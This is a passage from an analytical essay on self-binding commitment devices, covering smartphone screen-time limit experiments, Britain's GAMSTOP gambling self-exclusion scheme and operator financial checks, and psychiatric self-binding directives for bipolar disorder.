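In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested a stricter tool. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits. The results cover 1,933 people, who initially averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

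Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. When a user reached an app's limit, Phone Dashboard closed that app, and most users could then "snooze" the limit by asking for a number of extra minutes. The researchers randomly divided the limit group into five equal parts. One part could continue at once, three had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and one could not snooze at all. Users could also turn the limits off for good, and about 4 per cent did. The researchers allowed this so that people would not uninstall Phone Dashboard.

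Nobody had to set a limit, but 89 per cent set one that would have restricted their earlier use. More than three weeks after the final survey, 78 per cent still had one. Over 12 weeks, the limit group spent 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less on the six kinds of app than the control group. In the last week the difference was still 19 minutes a day, so the effect did not depend on novelty.

People had set limits that would have cut their earlier use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual reduction was smaller mainly because they snoozed the limits. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. That may be a success for someone who wanted to get off Facebook, but probably not for someone who wanted to sleep.

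The experiment gives better evidence of demand for commitment than the gym contracts did. Carrera and colleagues had shown that people sometimes accept an unfamiliar contract by mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also tended to report more trouble with their phones. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool. They were still partly naive about their future phone use. The control group underestimated its use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use.

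To measure habit, the researchers paid a separate random selection of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still 19 minutes lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. The more people use an app now, therefore, the harder it is to use it less later. Including this effect, the researchers estimate from their model that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, whereas the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment.

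Take-up was high partly because the surveys asked people how much they wanted to use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match. Without such help, few people may set limits. In the survey behind *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), 70 per cent of respondents felt they overused their phones, but only 20 per cent had ever tried an app that limits use. Some didn't know such apps existed. Among the rest, the main objection was that they did not want restrictions.

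### Dismissed reminders and disabled settings

People who do install a tool often disable the part that would interrupt them. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) examined the settings of 472 people who used Detox, an iPhone app that users can set to block another app briefly after, say, five minutes of continuous scrolling. Of these people, 252 (53 per cent) had turned this feature off or set the threshold so high that it never took effect. The true rate of abandonment is probably higher, because the count includes only people who still completed Detox's daily check-in, and not those who had deleted it.

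The researchers showed 138 of the 252 a suggestion to turn the feature back on, with a one-minute break after ten minutes of use, and 63 accepted. The suggestion appeared at the daily check-in, before people could open their restricted apps for the day, which is probably a better time to ask than while they are scrolling.

A reminder can still help even if people can dismiss it. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users an app called Wellspent. When users passed a limit they had set, the app showed a full-screen reminder that they could close and carry on. Only a third of the reminders led people to stop within a minute. But daily use of the app that each person found most problematic fell by about 29 minutes relative to the control group, and 25 people chose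 to keep Wellspent for another week when they no longer had to.

The number of reminders may explain how both results can be true. Wellspent displayed 19,522 reminders in one week, or around 80 a day per person, so even a low success rate produced many interruptions. A bug that repeated reminders after people had dismissed them may have added to the total. The reduction in use is uncertain because the study was small, many screen-time figures were missing, and the Wellspent group used their worst app more than the control group did at the start. One of the researchers worked for the app's maker. One participant said they simply changed the reminder interval when they wanted to use social media for longer.

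Over time, people may stop taking such tools seriously. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts in an online forum for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found that tools became less helpful as their novelty faded. Members dropped goals once they realised that missing them had no consequences, and some took the rewards they had promised themselves without doing the task. Members often switched to another tool, so those who abandoned one had not always given up on the goal.

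### Too weak, too strict, or out of sight

Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they also frustrate people into giving them up. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) draws this conclusion from earlier research, using time limits with an "Ignore Limit" option as its example of a weak design and website blockers without an override as its example of a strict one. It also cites the HabitLab experiment, in which users started with difficult restrictions and gradually moved to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones.

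Lukoff and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by changing what people see when they open an app. They built an Android app, SwitchTube, that plays YouTube videos in two modes. Explore opened on a page of recommendations and played one video after another. Focus opened on a search bar, hid recommendations and turned off autoplay. A third version let people switch freely between the two. Forty-six Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube tested each version for a week.

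On a seven-point scale, people typically rated their sense of control at 5.4 with the switch, 5.0 with Focus alone and 4.1 with Explore alone. Their ratings of how well their viewing matched their goals followed the same order, but on both measures the difference between the switch and Focus could have been due to chance. People changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some searched for a particular video in Focus and turned on the recommendations only after watching it.

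Focus did not reduce viewing. The median time was 145 minutes in the week with Focus, 117 with Explore and 107 with the switch. Participants thought the time in Focus was better spent, which matters because only 37 per cent of the goals in the researchers' survey of 606 YouTube users were about watching less. But the comparison was biased towards the switch in some ways. Everyone tried it last, and the researchers had made Explore worse than an ordinary video app by adding the word "viral" to every search. They also could not offer personal recommendations, which would probably have been more tempting. They did not measure how long people spent on YouTube itself.

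Lukoff and colleagues think the switch worked because it kept distractions off the screen at the start, so people had less to resist. That would help someone who opens YouTube to learn how to fix a tyre, but someone who opens it because she craves distraction can turn on Explore straight away.

### Five ways out of a limit

The designs differ mainly in what a person has to do to get past them.

| Exit | What the user does to continue | What it can hold back | Where it gives way |
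|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | Absent-minded use | The user stops noticing it |
| One-tap dismissal | Taps the screen | Absent-minded use | Any definite wish to continue |
| Effortful task | Types a phrase or a string of digits | Weak urges | Strong urges |
| Delay | Asks, then waits | Urges shorter than the wait | Urges that outlast it |
| Lock held by another person | Obtains the code from that person | Long urges too | The other person gives in, or the user finds another device |

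Reminders in particular weaken as people get used to them. According to *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), people learn to ignore routine pop-ups unrelated to what they are doing. Typing a long string of digits is harder to do without noticing, and the effort is immediate. But a manic user with energy to spare may hardly mind the typing, while an exhausted user might give up on an app she needs.

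An iPhone user can set the strongest lock by creating a passcode and turning on an option called Block at End of Limit. When the limit runs out, she gets one more minute before she needs the code. If she knows it, she can open the lock herself. Tech Lockdown's *How to Fix the “Ignore Limit” Screen Time Bypass for App Limits* therefore suggests having an "accountability partner", such as a friend, enforce the passcode.

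How well a limit works depends partly on whether it is reasonable. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a government-commissioned trial in May 2026 in which British teenagers tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or having no social media apps at all. The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance and led to the most requests for parents to override it, often because it cut off conversations. Families found the curfew easiest to enforce. The findings come from interviews about restrictions that families imposed, so they show more about how people argue with whoever controls a limit than about how well limits people choose for themselves work.

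### Why a delay is different from a refusal

A delay, unlike a refusal, leaves the decision to the user, but it postpones the result, and this can change what she decides. In the earlier example, the woman carried on because stopping meant a discomfort of 7 at once, while the later benefit of 10 counted for only 5. Suppose she now has to wait 20 minutes for more time. The discomfort she would avoid by asking for it is then also in the future, so it too counts for half, or 3.5. This is less than the 5 she assigns to the benefit, so she lets the limit stand.

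She can still get more time when she has a good reason. If she is waiting for news of a sick relative in a group chat and missing it would be a loss of 15 to her, that loss counts for 7.5, so she asks for the extension. She gets it 20 minutes late. That delay could matter in an emergency, so a phone should never delay emergency calls.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) make the same argument without the numbers in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*. They call the approach "flexibility through delay". This delay works if temptation fades quickly. Even someone who asks for more time because she wrongly expects her urge to last may have lost interest by the end of the wait.

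The best evidence for short waits comes from an app called one sec, which makes people wait before they open a distracting app and offers them the chance to turn back. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that one sec reduced openings by 57 per cent over six weeks in a study of 280 people. Because the app also offers the chance to turn back, the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the wait alone. Phone Dashboard's random assignment of delays should give a clearer answer, but in June 2026 Allcott and colleagues described that analysis as forthcoming.

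The right length for a wait depends on the urge it is meant to interrupt. *Just One More Clip*, an economic model of short videos, attributes the problem to decisions that recur before temptation has faded. A viewer who finishes one clip is already looking forward to the next. A two-minute wait might break that sequence, but it might do nothing for a gambler trying to win back a loss.

### When the state outlasts the delay

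A delay of minutes or hours has little effect on a state that lasts for weeks. Chang and Huang's patients had only partly recovered from mania after an average of three weeks in hospital. If the woman in the example is manic, the burden of keeping to her plan may be 12 now and still 12 in 20 minutes. She counts the future burden as 6 and the benefit as 5, so she asks for the extension and uses it.

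Phone Dashboard's rule that changes take effect the next day would not protect her for long either. She could remove every limit on the first morning of a three-week episode and have unrestricted access for the other twenty days. She would need to decide only once, whereas a person with a passing craving has to keep wanting access until the next day.

A delay of a month might outlast the episode, but it would also apply when she was well. If she took a job with night shifts, she would have to wait a month for her assistant to help her after midnight. If limits were quick to tighten and slow to loosen, she could at least add protection when she felt an episode coming on. But the assistant still could not distinguish a request to loosen the limit that came from mania from one that came from a new job. A friend who held the passcode could ask her about the job and notice that she had not slept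 since Tuesday.

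## Gambling self-exclusion

GAMSTOP is Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling. People register once, and every online gambling company with a British licence must then turn them away for at least six months. GAMSTOP never ends an exclusion early, however good the person's reason sounds. By contrast, a friend who holds the passcode to a block can tell whether a request to remove it comes from a new job or a manic episode, but can also give in.

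### From registration to removal

Signing up for GAMSTOP takes a few minutes. According to its privacy policy, registrants give their name, date of birth, address, earlier postcodes, and current and past email addresses and mobile numbers. They then prove their identity, usually by answering questions only they should be able to answer or by letting a verification company compare their face with their photo ID. The block can take up to 24 hours to start, according to GAMSTOP's *Before you start*.

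He also chooses a minimum term of six months, one year or five years. Since December 2024 he has been able to set the five-year term to renew automatically, up to four times. He can switch the renewal off only in the last six months of a term, and if he doesn't, he is excluded for another five years.

Many people want a block this strict. In a survey that GAMSTOP (2024) summarised, 55 per cent of users said they had registered to stop gambling online altogether. Of the 614,738 people on the register in mid-2026, more than half had chosen five years and only a quarter had chosen six months. Retail Times reported that more than half of those who chose five years in December 2025 added the renewal. Most of John's savers, by contrast, picked the smallest fine they could. Gamblers may know their problem better, because many register just after a big loss. A long term is also little sacrifice for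 someone who never wants to gamble again.

Gambling companies are responsible for enforcement. They must check their customers against the register every day, and again whenever someone tries to log in or open an account. The company sends the person's details in scrambled form, and GAMSTOP reports whether they match. Hippo Digital, a contractor that works on the system, says login checks take under 300 milliseconds. If the details match, the company should refuse access. It must also stop sending the person advertising, as GamCare's *New research* explains.

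The man cannot cancel during the term. Data protection law lets people withdraw their consent, so GAMSTOP uses its contract with him, rather than his consent, as the legal basis for holding his details on the register.

When a self-exclusion period ends, GAMSTOP's *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?* says that users get no message and the block continues for another seven years unless they ask to end it. According to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, they must get a code from their account and phone between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m., so they can't remove the block in the middle of the night. After they call, they have at least 24 hours to change their minds.

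### Why such a strict block can work

GAMSTOP refuses the man's login whatever state he is in, so it doesn't have to detect a craving. The same design would be useless for the woman with the AI assistant, because she needs the assistant for work during the day, but a man who wants to stop gambling loses little if he can't bet on a calm afternoon. Strotz's worry about irrevocable commitments also matters less here, because people rarely need to place a bet in an emergency. The exclusion period can therefore be long enough to outlast a manic episode of several weeks as well as an evening's urge.

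The scheme charges no penalty either. A saver who misjudged her willpower lost a day's wage, whereas a GAMSTOP user who tries to log in is refused and can try again the next night at no cost. Gamstop Group, the not-for-profit that runs the scheme, published the story of a former gambler, Deb, in its review of 2024. She tried to get round her five-year exclusion, but it stayed in place, and she renewed it as soon as it ended. The organisation presumably picked her story because it ended well, but it is still an example of a check that held after the person had turned against it.

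Once the minimum term is over, the block stays in place until the person phones to end it, so putting off the call prolongs the protection. By the end of 2024, 532,484 people had registered, about 433,000 of them before 2024, and 466,726 were still on the register. Retail Times reports that 47 per cent of people who register choose five years. If the same share did so in earlier years, roughly 230,000 people had shorter terms that had run out by the end of 2024. Only about 66,000 people had left, so at least seven in ten of those who were free to leave had stayed. Some must have wanted to stay, while others may have forgotten about the block or never got round to calling.

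### Ways round the block

The register works by matching details, so a small difference can let an excluded person through. The Gambling Commission warns of this in *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* and makes users responsible for keeping their details up to date, which leaves part of the enforcement with the gambler. An excluded person might also gamble in someone else's name. Hannah, whose partner had lost more than £100,000 by his own estimate, put herself on the register so that he couldn't use her details.

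Gambling companies have a reason to admit customers who have excluded themselves, because they keep whatever those customers lose. GAMSTOP, Britain's online self-exclusion scheme, began in April 2018, and the Gambling Commission made participation compulsory for online gambling companies about two years later. The Commission has since taken action against several companies that failed to use the scheme. People who exclude themselves therefore depend on a regulator that is willing to punish companies for letting them gamble.

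Self-exclusion is harder to enforce in betting shops, because most customers walk in without showing who they are. Ipsos MORI's *Process and Impact Evaluation of the Multi-Operator Self-Exclusion Schemes* (2020), which draws on 2019 interviews and workshops with staff and users of several schemes, found that casinos and bingo halls with membership cards caught excluded people fairly well. Betting shops and arcades relied on staff to remember faces from photographs, or on facial recognition software that was not very good. Some staff lacked the confidence to challenge a person they recognised.

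Users wanted longer exclusions, but a longer term gives staff more faces to remember, and those faces change over time. Exclusions covered only certain shops, and people who kept gambling mostly went to shops outside the area. A few started gambling online or gambled online more, and some of them later joined GAMSTOP. There were too few interviews to show how common any of this was. Many users still said the schemes had helped. Even some who had broken their exclusion said so, because they had to travel further or staff cut their visit short.

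The betting-shop scheme has since replaced phone registration with an online form. According to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*, the scheme lets people exclude themselves for up to 18 months and has just over 9,000 people registered, a tiny fraction of GAMSTOP's total.

Other tools close some of the gaps. Gamban software blocks gambling sites on a phone or computer, including foreign ones that GAMSTOP doesn't cover. Most British banks also let customers block card payments to gambling companies.

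| Check | How it recognises gambling or the gambler | How the user can end it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP | Matches personal details at login | By phone, after the minimum term | Unlicensed sites, changed details |
| Betting-shop scheme | Staff remember a face | After a term of up to 18 months | Missed faces, shops not on the list |
| Gamban | Blocks known sites on the device | After a chosen term of six months to five years | Other devices, removal of the software |
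| Bank block | Reads the type of business from the payment | Switches it off and waits, usually 48 or 72 hours | Wrongly labelled businesses, other cards |

The biggest gap in GAMSTOP is the unlicensed market. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* describes websites that advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". These sites target people who have self-excluded and don't check the register, so those people can find somewhere to gamble with a web search.

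Estimates of how many people do this come from different groups. In the 2024 survey of GAMSTOP users, 8 per cent said they had used unlicensed operators, which would be about 49,000 people on the current register. A study by the organisation Deal Me Out covered 100 people with experience of addiction who had already used illegal sites, and found that 67 per cent were using them to get round GAMSTOP. GAMSTOP replied in a newsletter that its own survey was far larger. The two findings are compatible, because most excluded people may stay away from illegal sites even though most addicted customers of those sites are excluded people.

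### What users report and what nobody measured

The research company Ipsos produced the 8 per cent figure in an evaluation between April and June 2024. It sent a survey to 175,000 GAMSTOP users, of whom 4,651 (2.7 per cent) replied, and also interviewed 40 people. Among those who replied, 78 per cent said GAMSTOP had delivered the results they hoped for and 75 per cent said they no longer gambled online. According to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* (2024), 48 per cent no longer gambled at all. More than one in four still reported that gambling had a very negative effect on their finances or mental health.

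Satisfaction with a self-exclusion service is a poor measure of whether users have stopped gambling. Credit Connect reports that 73 per cent of users were satisfied with the service overall, compared with 85 per cent of those who no longer gambled. This implies that about 62 per cent of those who still gambled in some form were satisfied. They may have had good reason to be, since half of all users had registered partly to spend less.

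The figures on gambling are more relevant, but they too are self-reported rather than taken from betting accounts or bank statements. They also don't fully match, since a quarter of users still gambled online but only 8 per cent admitted using an unlicensed site. Some of the others may have left the scheme or got through because their details did not match. Others may not have known that a site was unlicensed, or preferred not to say.

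The low response rate could make a large difference. If only half of all users had really stopped gambling online, but they were three times as likely to answer the survey as those who had not, the survey would report that 75 per cent had stopped. The bias might also run the other way if angry users were keener to answer. With 97 per cent of the replies missing, the survey data can't show which way it ran.

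Even a perfect survey of users wouldn't show how much the block itself achieved, because people who register have already decided to change something, often at the worst point of their gambling, and some would have cut down anyway. The GAMSTOP evaluation had no randomly chosen control group, unlike John's study of savers. Users who chose five years were more likely to have stopped gambling completely than those who chose shorter terms. The longer block may have helped them, or they may have chosen it because they were more determined. Ipsos concluded that the scheme worked best for people with a lasting commitment to gambling less.

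In an earlier study, Ipsos interviewed 30 people about three years after they had excluded themselves (Payment Expert, 2023). Many had signed up around the time the pandemic closed betting shops, arcades and casinos. The closures played a large part in breaking their habits, so the effect of self-exclusion is hard to isolate. The interviewees wanted more choice over the length of the exclusion, and some asked for a lifetime option (SBC News, 2023), which GAMSTOP's self-renewing term comes close to providing.

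The newest evaluation, from June 2026, covers GAMSTOP, Gamban and GamCare, the charity that runs Britain's gambling helpline, which promote their services together as TalkBanStop. TalkBanStop (2026) reported that 68 per cent of users found it "much easier" to gamble less with more than one of the three, and that 54 per cent strongly agreed that tools combined with support had changed their behaviour. Those percentages come from a one-hour online session with 55 people, so 68 per cent is about 37 people. The researchers recruited them from Gamban users who had claimed a free licence. People who had given up before claiming one, or who used only GAMSTOP, had little chance of being included.

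Participants said the combination helped because the blocks made gambling hard enough to interrupt an impulse, and the helpline's advisers had talked them through setting the blocks up. They also listed gaps in the blocks, including foreign sites, cryptocurrency payments, betting shops and devices on which they could uninstall the software. These accounts can help improve the tools, but they can't show how much less people gambled.

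Gambling companies probably hold better evidence in their records of refused logins, which show when an excluded person tried to gamble and was blocked. Comparing the number of refused logins with the same people's bank payments to gambling sites would show how often the block works when someone wants to get past it. GAMSTOP's privacy policy already allows companies to pass on details of login attempts.

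### Failure at enrolment

Ipsos MORI cites a survey for the Gambling Commission in which 5 per cent of gamblers had excluded themselves, and another 42 per cent knew that they could but had not. These figures alone don't prove that the check fails at enrolment, since many people only buy the occasional lottery ticket and don't need to exclude themselves. The interviews and focus groups provide better evidence. Some gamblers described risky habits but saw no reason to register because they did not think gambling was harming them. Others thought that exclusion would not work, or that shop staff had too much to gain from letting people continue gambling.

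Those who did register had usually looked for help themselves after a shock, such as a big loss. Any obstacle at that moment can keep them from registering, because they may have changed their minds by the next day. In 2019, some venues let only a manager sign people up, and the manager might not be there. Betting-shop customers had to phone a call centre and list the shops one by one. Some frontline staff even advised people against the scheme because they considered it too uncompromising.

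TalkBanStop figures show that many people drop out even after asking for help. In 2024–25, helpline advisers sent 12,197 links for a free copy of Gamban, and 6,426 of them (53 per cent) led to a sign-up, down from 71 per cent the year before. TalkBanStop suggests that a change in how people claimed the free copy may explain the fall. If so, a few extra steps stopped many people who had already contacted a helpline from signing up.

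Gamstop Group's *Corporate* page reports that during the 2026 World Cup, registrations usually fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, most of all on the next working day. Some of the dip is surely because people were watching football. But the timing also fits the hot-cold pattern, in which people sign up once the excitement is over and they can see what it cost. A scheme that relies on gamblers to enrol themselves will tend not to protect them during the match.

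### Checks that operators must run anyway

British rules also require online gambling companies to monitor all their customers for markers of harm, such as rising spending, long sessions and changes in how someone plays, and to step in when they find them. These markers don't depend on the gambler's own decision, but companies have less reason to notice them than a friend would, since the customers with the most markers may also be the most profitable. Ipsos MORI found that staff in shops often lacked the confidence to approach a customer who seemed to be in trouble.

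A second duty leaves less to the operator's judgement. Since 28 February 2025, an online operator has had to run a financial vulnerability check on any customer whose net deposits (money paid in minus money taken out) reach £150 within 30 days, or about £5 a day. The operator searches public records for bankruptcy orders and unpaid debts. The Gambling Commission phased the rule in, starting with a threshold of £500 on 30 August 2024. According to *Gambling White Paper Consultations*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the rule has the same force as a condition of the operator's licence.

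The check identifies only some of the people at risk. Someone in a first manic episode who has a good job and no debts would pass it, even on the night she lost her savings. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so a man can deposit £140 with each of five companies, £700 in total, without triggering a check. Gamstop Group supplies the technology for GamProtect, an industry project meant to help companies share information about customers at risk, but at the end of 2024 it covered only seven companies and almost 7,000 people.

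According to the Gambling Commission's summary, the government's 2023 White Paper proposed a further level of more detailed checks for anyone who lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. The Commission piloted these checks, called financial risk assessments, with the largest online companies. By May 2025 the third stage of the pilot was over and the Commission was analysing the results, according to the law firm Wiggin.

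There is little evidence on the simpler check, and most of it comes from the industry. Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says* covers its first months, at the £500 threshold. Sixty-eight per cent of the operators had already been running a check of this kind voluntarily for years, and another 26 per cent had introduced one in anticipation of the rule. The rule therefore changed little for most of them, which may be why they noticed so few side effects. Their answers don't show whether customers lost less money or came to less harm. The Commission plans further research at the lower threshold.

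Many respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation thought the thresholds were too low and would catch too many people, while others pointed out that even these sums could hurt people with little money to spare. The Commission replied to the first group that the check was light and did not interrupt the customer. On privacy, it says the check uses only publicly available information and applies only to customers who reach the threshold. That is a reasonable answer for a search of court records, but a weaker one for the detailed assessments, which draw on credit data.

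Self-exclusion also reduces privacy, even for people who never chose it. Gambling companies send GAMSTOP the details of everyone who tries to log in, to find out which customers are excluded. GAMSTOP keeps these details only as long as it needs them for the match. After someone leaves the register, GAMSTOP continues to tell companies for seven years that the person was once on it.

The other main objection is that checks drive customers to illegal sites. The press release *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling* (EIN Presswire, 2025) put the revenue of illegal sites in Great Britain at £583 million in 2024 and £379 million in the first half of 2025, and reported that their share of the online market grew from about 7 to 9 per cent. Illegal revenue is hard to measure, and growth during the months when the checks came in doesn't show that they caused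 it.

The Commission's reply about interruption also applies here, because a customer who never notices a check has no reason to leave because of it. This defence doesn't work for GAMSTOP, which is supposed to stop people. There, the Commission and GAMSTOP try to make unlicensed sites harder to find by reporting illegal operators and getting their advertising removed. Perhaps only 8 per cent of users go to these sites, but in the Ipsos survey they were more likely than other users to be suffering harm from gambling, and unlicensed sites have no duty to look for signs of it.

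## Psychiatric directives that authorise treatment against a later refusal

Psychiatric treatment has to start when an episode begins and stop when it ends, because a hospital can't treat a healthy woman by force for five years in case she becomes manic. Somebody has to judge when an episode has begun or ended, often while the patient insists that nothing is wrong. GAMSTOP doesn't need this judgement. It can turn gamblers away every day for five years because they lose little by being unable to bet.

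In a self-binding directive, a patient writes down, while she is well, how her episodes begin and what treatment she wants even if she later refuses it. Researchers usually judge other psychiatric advance documents by whether they keep people out of hospital, but a self-binding directive is meant to get someone into treatment early enough to prevent damage.

### Writing a directive while well

Del Villar and Ryan (2020), in *Self-binding directives for mental health treatment*, illustrate these directives with an invented patient, Mr A, a happily married 45-year-old bank employee with bipolar disorder. When he starts becoming manic, he sleeps less and spends the night telling his wife about his plans to leave the bank and go into business. He usually refuses medication at this stage, and doctors generally can't force it on him because he isn't causing serious harm. Last time, he went on to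 spend thousands of dollars on things he didn't need and kiss a colleague. He therefore signs a directive consenting to compulsory medication once he shows early signs such as disturbed sleep, racing ideas and rapid speech, provided that doctors think he lacks decision-making capacity when he refuses it.

The signs have to be personal, because a doctor who has never met Mr A can't tell whether he always talks this fast, though relatives often can. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals who had worked with one, and a policy expert. One patient recalled that her sister had phoned the clinic to say she was becoming ill. The staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister was proved right.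 Another patient had written that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, and admitted it was hard to say where excitement ended and illness began.

Crisis PACk, a project in south-east London, gave patients a template for describing such signs. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients use it to describe how they think, talk and behave once they can no longer make decisions about treatment. They also write down when they want professionals to assess them for compulsory admission, and what could go wrong if nobody admits them. Completing the document took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and another 78 with a clinician.

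Part of the clinician's job is to warn the patient about requests that a hospital won't carry out. One man in the Dutch study had asked in his directive for biperiden instead of an antipsychotic during a psychosis. Biperiden only relieves the side effects of antipsychotics, so his doctors didn't comply, and he concluded that they were trying to save money. He said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. If someone had explained the problem while he was writing the directive, he might have chosen a treatment that he could get.

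### Before or after a loss of capacity

Mr A's directive lets clinicians override his refusal only if he has lost capacity, but some directives also let them override a refusal by a patient who still has it. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, call the first kind capacity-sensitive and the second capacity-insensitive. They reviewed 50 articles and found that many did not make clear which kind they covered.

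The reviewers recommend capacity-sensitive directives, partly because these avoid an objection that goes back to John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that a contract to become a slave is void because it gives up the freedom that makes contracts worth respecting. A patient who can still weigh up his treatment but may no longer refuse it has arguably signed away something similar. The objection is weaker if he has temporarily lost the ability to make the decision.

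But waiting until capacity is lost may defeat the directive's purpose. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and a person in an unusual mood may still have it. On his first sleepless night, Mr A could probably explain what the medication does, describe what happened last time, and say that he would rather wait and see. A doctor who applies the test properly may have to accept that. A week later he may be unable to weigh anything up, but by then he could have resigned from the bank. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) likewise report that it can be hard to tell whether patients showing their early warning signs have lost capacity, and so whether the directive applies yet.

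Treating earlier means treating unnecessarily more often. Suppose Mr A has ten spells of bad sleep a year and two of them turn into mania. If doctors treat him at the first sign, eight of the ten treatments are unnecessary, and he may have the capacity to refuse all eight. If they wait until he lacks capacity, they treat him only twice, but late both times. Requiring a second sign, such as rapid speech, might cut the unnecessary treatments to one or two but delay treatment by a few days. That is probably the best use of a personal list of signs, but it depends on Mr A's episodes resembling one another.

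South Australia has a legal way round the problem. Del Villar and Ryan explain that people there can specify in the directive which symptoms or behaviours indicate that their capacity is impaired, and the directive takes effect when those appear. If Mr A chose three nights without sleep, his directive would take effect after the third, even if a doctor who met him the next morning would have said that he still had capacity.

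### What people with bipolar disorder want

Many people who might need a directive like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 719 (77 per cent) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13 per cent) were undecided and 90 (10 per cent) were against.

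The survey also asked people for their reasons, and 565 gave usable answers. Supporters mostly wanted to be overruled because they distrusted their own judgement when ill. Of the 463 supporters among them, 411 (89 per cent) wrote that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as ensuring treatment or reducing risk, and eight mentioned suicide. Sixty-two per cent of respondents had been in hospital for their mental health, and a third had been detained there. Past detention was more common among supporters (36 per cent) than opponents (25 per cent), so it doesn't seem to have put most people off.

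Half of the 65 opponents had practical objections, such as that they might change their mind while well and forget to update the document. One had a controlling family and found the thought of being committed to a plan forever daunting. Twenty-six opponents said that their thinking when ill was still valid, and 26 said that overruling it would violate their rights or show them no respect, an objection that disability-rights campaigners also make. A directive to treat mania would not protect anything that one person wanted when well, because they enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and did far more damage when depressed. They expected any psychiatrist to press for treatment of both.

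A few opponents had the opposite fear, that a document written a year earlier would stop doctors from doing what was necessary. Almost all of the 37 undecided people who gave reasons had practical doubts too. One asked how anyone could know that the writer had been well when they wrote it, or that someone had not befriended them for their money.

The survey is better evidence that people support the principle of self-binding than that they want to write such a directive. Only 5.6 per cent of those on the mailing list completed it, counting carers, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. Most of those who explained their answers were white, female and well educated. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. It then asked whether an advance care plan should stand even if the person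 no longer agreed with it during an episode. It didn't mention force or compulsory admission, so someone could easily say yes and still refuse to authorise an injection under restraint. One opponent seems to have imagined a plan to stay at home, which doctors would have to ignore if the patient became dangerous.

Gergel and colleagues also conclude that most respondents seemed to assume clinicians would overrule them only after an unmistakable change in their thinking. This gives some support to capacity-sensitive directives over the alternatives scholars have proposed, which ignore capacity, depend on risk, or treat capacity as a matter of degree. But respondents were mostly describing severe illness, so their answers are a poor guide to what doctors should do on Mr A's first sleepless night.

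### Fifty articles and one patient

The academic literature is more divided. In the review by Stephenson and colleagues, 38 of the 50 articles mentioned the argument that self-binding directives promote autonomy, and 26 mentioned that they diminish it. The reviewers suggest that the two sides mean different things by autonomy. If doctors medicate Mr A against his will, he loses the freedom to do what he wants that day, but he may be better able to live by his long-term plans. Five articles appealed to precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier considered decision over their later self. The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, even if its author rejected it, so the totals measure how much attention an argument gets, not its quality.

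Only seven of the articles contained empirical evidence, and it was about what patients, relatives and clinicians thought of directives. The earliest article dates from 1981, so after four decades of debate there was still almost no evidence about what happens to people who use a directive.

The first case report of that experience appeared in February 2026. Its subject, whom Stephenson and colleagues call Jessica, is a widow in her fifties with two dependent children. She had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been hospitalised four times, once involuntarily. When she joined the Crisis PACk project, she had just been offered a new job. Earlier manias had seriously damaged her work and personal life, and she wanted treatment to start soon enough this time to protect the job. She knew that she might refuse admission when ill, and that she tended to stop taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic,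 because when manic she cared more about not gaining weight than about calming down.

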